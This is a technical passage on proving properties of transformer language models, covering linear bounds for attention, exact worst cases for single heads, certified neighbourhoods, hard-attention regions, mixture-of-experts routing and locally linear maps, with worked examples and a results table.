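With a larger radius, one proof can cover many prompts. If three tokens, including the original, lie within $r$ at each of 20 positions, it covers $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. These prompts all have the same length and differ only by one-for-one token substitutions. They may also differ in meaning, since "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts and may have similar vectors. The property being proved must then be one that should hold for both words, such as never producing a certain output. A larger ball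 is also harder to verify, partly because most of its volume consists of vectors that no text produces.

Testing can't make up for the lack of exact linear regions. The number of prompts of any fixed length is finite, but GLM-5's vocabulary allows about $8 \times 10^{51}$ prompts of ten tokens, which is far too many to test.

A neighbourhood guarantee is more useful when the input isn't text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 also accept images, and an image can change by one brightness step in a single pixel, so even a small ball of pixel values contains many real images. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also skip the embedding table and feed in vectors directly, and defending against that kind of attack requires a guarantee that covers the space between prompts.

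## 2020 to 2026: what replaces exact regions in transformers

A transformer has no affine map that holds throughout a region of embeddings, but a verifier can still find affine lower and upper bounds on its output over a given set of inputs. If the lower bound is positive on the whole set, the output is too. Like a proof about a linear region, this proof covers untested inputs. But if the gap between the bounds is too wide, the verifier can't prove a property even when the property is true.

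### Linear bounds for each step

The small attention head in the previous section also computes the SiLU curve $t/(1 + e^{-t})$, which bends upward for $t$ between 0 and 2. On that interval, the curve therefore lies below the straight line between its ends, $0.881t$, and above its tangent at $t = 1$, $0.928t - 0.197$. Later steps can use these two lines, which are at most 0.197 apart, instead of the curve.

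An attention score is a sum of products of a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$, so it needs planes instead of lines. Zhouxing Shi and four co-authors worked out linear bounds for the parts of a transformer in 2020. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain the one for products. Suppose $q$ lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$. Then $(q - q_L)(k_U - k)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

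$$qk \le k_U\,q + q_L\,k - q_L k_U.$$

The product $(q - q_L)(k - k_L)$ gives a lower bound in the same way.

To bound a whole model, the verifier works backward from the output, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe. For a lower bound, it replaces each step's result with a linear bound in terms of that step's input, using the lower bound where the coefficient is positive and the upper bound where it is negative. In the end only an affine function $a \cdot x + c$ of the embeddings is left. If every entry of $x$ can move by up to $\varepsilon$ from a tested input $x_0$, the output is at least

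$$a \cdot x_0 + c - \varepsilon\sum_i |a_i|.$$

The gaps accumulate from layer to layer, so tighter planes help most in deep models. When $q$ and $k$ both range from 0 to 1, the 2020 bound is $qk \le q$. At $q = 0.9$ and $k = 0.2$ the product is 0.18, but the bound allows 0.9. An equally valid plane, $qk \le k$, allows only 0.2. The smaller of the two is a better bound everywhere, but it isn't linear. Liu and colleagues therefore write it as

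$$\min(q, k) = q - \max(0, q - k),$$

which contains a ReLU. A standard lower bound for a ReLU with input $z$ is $\alpha z$, for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and this gives $qk \le (1 - \alpha)q + \alpha k$. Their verifier adjusts the $\alpha$ values by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out. Every $\alpha$ in the range gives a valid bound, so a bad choice can make a proof fail but never make it wrong.

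A faster version picks 0 or 1 for each $\alpha$ by comparing how far the ReLU's input can go above and below zero. However, the paper's formulas for these two distances both simplify to $(q_U - q_L)(k_U - k_L)$, so the comparison is always a tie unless the verifier uses information about $q$ and $k$ beyond their separate ranges.

Liu and colleagues tested encoders with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, on sentiment classification. They let one word's vector vary at a time and looked for the largest distance at which they could prove the answer stays the same. The tuned bounds did about as well as those from 2020 with one layer, but gave a distance up to 3.6 times as large with six.

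A verifier can also split the problem into cases. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes both cases exactly linear, while each half of a smooth curve is still curved. Splitting still tightens the bounds quickly for smooth functions. For example, splitting the SiLU interval at $t = 1$, with a new chord and tangent in each half, reduces the largest gap from 0.197 to 0.059. Shi and colleagues compute good splitting points for each kind of function in advance and store them in a table. For a network with sine activations, this raised the share of problems solved from 4% to 60%. Their method also handles vision transformers and is part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2023 and 2024. Splitting always ends for ReLUs, because there are only finitely many on/off combinations, but it may never end for smooth functions if the property holds without any margin.

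### Exact answers for one attention head

Bounding one step at a time has a cost that better planes cannot remove. Take a head with a fixed query and two tokens. One token has score 0 and value 0. The other has score $u$ and value $1 - u$, where $u$ can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The output is

$$\frac{1 - u}{1 + e^{-u}},$$

which is at most 0.57. Separate bounds allow the second token a weight of up to 0.62 and a value of up to 1.5, which together give 0.93. No input comes close to this, because the weight is highest at $u = 0.5$ and the value at $u = -0.5$.

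*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that methods of this kind add up the worst cases of the separate steps, even when no single input produces them all. Ataei's method tracks how weights and values vary together. On the heads of GPT-2 small, its bounds are typically four to twenty times tighter than those of standard bound propagation.

If the query is fixed, one can even find the exact worst case. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ and $h_j$ its value in the direction of interest. The head's output is an average of the $h_j$ with weights proportional to $e^{s_j}$, so it exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

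$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0.$$

Each term involves a single token, so one can maximise the terms separately and then search for the $\lambda$ at which the total is zero.

When the query varies too, the problem becomes NP-hard, even for two tokens whose vectors range over boxes. Ataei also proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/200 of the output's range once the scores can move by a moderate amount. The difficulty comes from multiplying queries by keys. The softmax alone is easy if each score has its own limits and the values are fixed, because the largest output puts every score at one end of its range. Sorting the tokens by value and trying each cut-off between low and high scores finds this maximum. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses this kind of exact solution in a verifier, which remains practical with 512 scores. Its tests on real data used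 small attention models that classify handwritten digits.

Text is easier in one respect, because an attacker can only swap tokens for other tokens. The example in the previous section had three options at each of 20 positions, which gives 3.5 billion prompts. For one head, Ataei finds the exact worst case by fixing each option for the query in turn and solving the easy problem that remains, which requires computing fewer than 200 scores. This works directly in the first layer. In later layers, a token's vector depends on the choices at other positions, so the options no longer vary independently.

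### Neighbourhoods of a prompt in whole models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends guarantees through several layers. The method uses the model's derivatives at the tested prompt to approximate it linearly, then adds an error term for the curvature around that prompt. In one GPT-2 experiment, the method keeps the 128 most influential of 6,144 input directions and includes the rest in the error term.

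The table compares what these methods have covered.

| Work | Model | What may vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Encoders with up to 6 layers, TinyBERT | One word's vector | Proved distance up to 3.6 times that of the 2020 bounds |
| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | The vectors that the head reads | Bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter than bound propagation |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-tiny, sentiment | Every embedding entry, by up to 0.002 | Same answer certified for 95 of 100 inputs |
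| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, next token | Every embedding entry, by up to 0.002 | Same token certified for 45 of 50 inputs against the 20 likeliest tokens, 20 of 50 against the whole vocabulary |

The results for whole models are supported by testing rather than proof, although Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound. A linear approximation gives a guarantee only if its error has a proven limit. Zhang and colleagues have such a limit, but in practice they use a smaller estimate from sampled points, multiplied by 1.5 for BERT-tiny and by 2 for GPT-2. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but the error could be larger at a point that nobody sampled.

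The neighbourhoods are also tiny. In BERT-tiny, even the two closest token vectors differ by 0.030 in some entry, so a change of 0.002 cannot turn one token into another, and each certificate covers only one real text.

Certificates for the first layer don't need the sampled estimate, and they can distinguish heads that look alike on single prompts. Earlier researchers had described heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2's first layer as attending to an earlier copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name, letting every entry vary by up to 0.0005. They proved that head 10's most-attended token stays the same throughout the neighbourhood for all 60 prompts, but could prove this for head 1 for only one prompt.

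They also built much larger sets, up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual neighbourhood, from five paraphrases of equal length. For one head in BERT-tiny's first layer, they still proved in 43% to 57% of cases that the most-attended token stays the same throughout the set. These sets contain several real sentences, but the proof covers only which token one head attends to most, not the model's answer.

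### Letting the temperature go to zero

An alternative to bounding softmax is to replace it with a limit that has exact regions. This approach divides all scores by a positive number $\tau$, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The ordinary model has $\tau = 1$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets all the weight. This is the zero-temperature limit, also called hard attention.

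Su and Liu study this limit for one query $q$ while the keys $k_1, \dots, k_N$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_N$ of the $N$ tokens stay fixed. Token $j$ has the highest score when $q \cdot k_j \ge q \cdot k_l$ for every other token $l$. These inequalities are linear in $q$, so each token's routing cell, the set of queries for which it has the highest score, is convex. Inside the cell, the head's output is the constant $v_j$.

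The cells form a power diagram, which assigns each point to the site with the smallest squared distance after subtracting a weight for that site. If the sites are the keys and each weight is the key's squared length, the quantity to minimise is

$$\|q - k_j\|^2 - \|k_j\|^2 = \|q\|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k_j,$$

which is smallest where the score is largest. Some tokens never win. With the keys $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the plane has three cells. Adding a fourth key at $(0.2, 0.2)$ creates no new cell, because this key lies inside the triangle of the other three and one of them always has a higher score.

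One head therefore makes at most $N$ cells. With $H$ heads, the cells overlap in at most $N^H$ combinations, and each of the $L$ layers can subdivide the pieces that the earlier layers made. If the model dimension $d$ is small, it limits the count further. For a model of fixed shape with ReLU feed-forward blocks, Su and Liu prove that the largest possible number of linear regions grows with the length of the text in proportion to

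$$N^{\min(H,\,d-1)\,L}.$$

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a model dimension of 768, so a model of this shape would have an exponent of 144. For long texts, doubling the number of tokens would multiply the maximum number of regions by about $2 \times 10^{43}$. As with Montúfar's networks, this maximum is for the best possible weights, and the construction works by folding. The count leaves out normalisation and covers changes to only one token's vector, with the context fixed.

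The real softmax has the same winner as hard attention at every temperature, but its output is only approximately constant inside a cell. Suppose the winning token $i$ leads every other score by at least $\delta$. Each other token then has a weight of at most $e^{-\delta/\tau}$, and moves the output away from $v_i$ by at most that weight times the distance between the two values. If $D$ is the largest such distance, the total error is at most

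$$D\,(N - 1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}.$$

The error shrinks exponentially as the query moves away from the cell's borders. With 1,000 tokens at the ordinary temperature, a lead of 10 limits the error to 4.5% of $D$. A lead of 5 gives a limit of 6.7 times $D$, which is useless because the error can never exceed $D$. The lead must be greater than about 7 for the bound to fall below $D$, and longer texts require a larger lead. A head that averages over many tokens never has such a lead, so hard attention is a poor model of it. Even a small error in one layer can change which token scores highest in the next, if the top two scores there are close.

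### When the whole text varies

The cells are convex only because the keys are fixed. In a real prompt, changing the text changes the queries and keys together, and Su and Liu point out that the scores are then generally quadratic in the embeddings.

Two tokens are enough to show the effect. Let each embedding be a single number that also serves as the token's query, key and value. The last token, $x$, attends to itself with score $x^2$ and to an earlier token, $y$, with score $xy$. At $(x, y) = (2, 1)$ the scores are 4 and 2, so $x$ attends to itself and the output is 2. At $(-1, 10)$ the scores are 1 and −10, so $x$ again attends to itself and the output is −1. At the midpoint, $(0.5, 5.5)$, the scores are 0.25 and 2.75, so $x$ attends to $y$ instead and the output is 5.5.

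The model takes the same route and applies the same map at both ends, but a tester who required an output of at most 2 would pass both ends and miss the failure in between. Hard attention restores a shared affine map, but a convex property that holds at the tested inputs can still fail elsewhere in their convex hull. With more numbers per token, the borders are usually curved as well, so a linear program can't describe a cell. The output also jumps where the winning token changes, because the two tokens usually have different values.

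### Routing between experts

Mixture-of-experts layers already select experts discretely, so no limit is needed. The router's scores are affine in the layer's input vector. A given set of experts is selected when each of them scores at least as high as every expert outside the set, so the input vectors that lead to that selection form a convex region.

Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, count the regions when a router picks $k$ of $m$ experts and each expert is a ReLU network with $w$ hidden neurons. For $d$ inputs, they find that the maximum grows in proportion to

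$$\binom{m}{k}(kw)^d.$$

The first factor is the number of possible sets of experts. The second grows at the same rate as Zaslavsky's count for a single layer made up of the $kw$ neurons in the chosen experts.

The count covers only the borders where the choice of experts or a ReLU's state changes. It ignores the softmax weights the layer uses to mix the chosen experts' outputs. This makes no difference if $k = 1$, because the only chosen expert has weight 1 and the layer is piecewise linear. With two or more experts, the weights vary inside each region. For example, two experts with the constant outputs 0 and 1 can produce a smooth S-shaped curve. Most current models choose two or more experts, so the formula counts regions that share a set of experts but not an affine map.

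### A linear map for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gives up neighbourhoods altogether and looks for a linear map that reproduces a real model's output on a single prompt. The method runs the model and freezes the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and part of each activation function at the values they have for that prompt. Only linear operations remain, so the model's output vector becomes a sum of matrices applied to the token embeddings,

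$$y = \sum_i J_i\,x_i.$$

Golden tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. In single precision, the map typically reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million.

This accuracy is not evidence that the map holds for other inputs. For any non-zero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $y\,x^\top / \|x\|^2$ reproduces $y$ exactly, whatever the model does on other inputs. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own operations. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

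SiLU shows why such a map fails for the next prompt. The function multiplies $t$ by $1/(1 + e^{-t})$, which is 0.881 at $t = 2$. Freezing that factor gives the map $0.881t$, which is correct at $t = 2$, but at $t = 1$ it gives 0.881 while SiLU gives 0.731. The map also mispredicts the effect of even the smallest change from $t = 2$, because its slope is 0.88 and SiLU's slope there is 1.09.

In a ReLU network, the frozen factors are the zeros and ones of the activation pattern, which stay the same until the input crosses into another linear region, whereas a transformer's frozen factors change with almost any change to the input.

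Golden acknowledges that the map becomes very different a short distance from the prompt, but argues that this matters less for language models because real prompts are isolated points. This argument helps if the aim is to explain one answer. But isolation makes it harder to carry a test result over to the next prompt, because that prompt lies outside the immediate neighbourhood of the first. Computing a new map for the next prompt requires running the model on it, which already gives the answer.

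Golden also applied one prompt's map to other prompts. Mixing the map from the prompt "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer steered the models toward the bridge. After "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the map carried a concept to the new prompt but did not reproduce the model's usual output there.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) also freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators to explain how a model reaches an answer. Its explanations likewise apply to only one prompt, and they don't show why the model attended to particular tokens or whether it would attend to them again if the wording changed.

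### Changing the architecture

Developers could instead build models with fewer curved parts. This has worked well outside language. Golden cites research from 2023 in which restricting the architecture of powerful image-denoising networks made them exactly piecewise linear.

The easiest change to a transformer is to use ReLUs in the feed-forward blocks, and normalisation can be simplified too. The six-layer encoders of Liu and colleagues use ReLUs and a normalisation that leaves out the variance, so it does not divide by a number that depends on the input. The encoders correctly classified 82% to 83% of the sentences in one sentiment data set and 91% in another. These figures do not show how much the changes reduced accuracy, and sentiment classification is much easier than general language modelling.

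One could replace each normalisation denominator in a trained model with a fixed number. Su and Liu note that normalisation with fixed statistics is affine, and that the neighbouring layers can absorb it. This would also remove the limit on the final scores, which was why the previous section ruled out any affine piece except a constant one. But it changes the model's outputs, so tests of the original model would not apply to the new one.

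Attention is harder to change. Sparsemax is a replacement for softmax whose weights are piecewise linear in the scores and can be exactly zero. For two tokens with scores 0 and $t$, it gives the second token a weight of $(1 + t)/2$ when $t$ is between −1 and 1, a weight of 0 below that range and a weight of 1 above it. If the tokens' values are also 0 and $t$, the head's output is

$$
\begin{cases}
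0 & \text{if } t \le -1,\\
t(1 + t)/2 & \text{if } -1 < t < 1,\\
t & \text{if } t \ge 1.
\end{cases}
$$

The output is exactly linear at both ends and quadratic in the middle, because there the weight and the value both depend on $t$. Piecewise linear weights therefore don't make attention piecewise linear. Sparsemax still has an advantage over softmax, because a token gets all the weight once its score leads every other score by at least 1, and the head then behaves exactly as in the zero-temperature limit. According to Ataei, mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with whole-number choices, can find the exact worst case for sparsemax attention.

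A model with ReLUs, fixed normalisation and hard attention would apply the same affine map to all inputs that activate the same ReLUs and make each head attend to the same positions. These sets of inputs would still have gaps and curved borders, because attention multiplies queries by keys. If every head used a fixed learned query instead, the first layer's attention scores would be affine in the embeddings, and the sets would be convex. Since the model would be affine on each set, the same would hold in every later layer. The model's linear regions would then be convex, like those of a ReLU network, although its output could jump at their borders. The drawback is that no head could adjust its query to the text or the current token.
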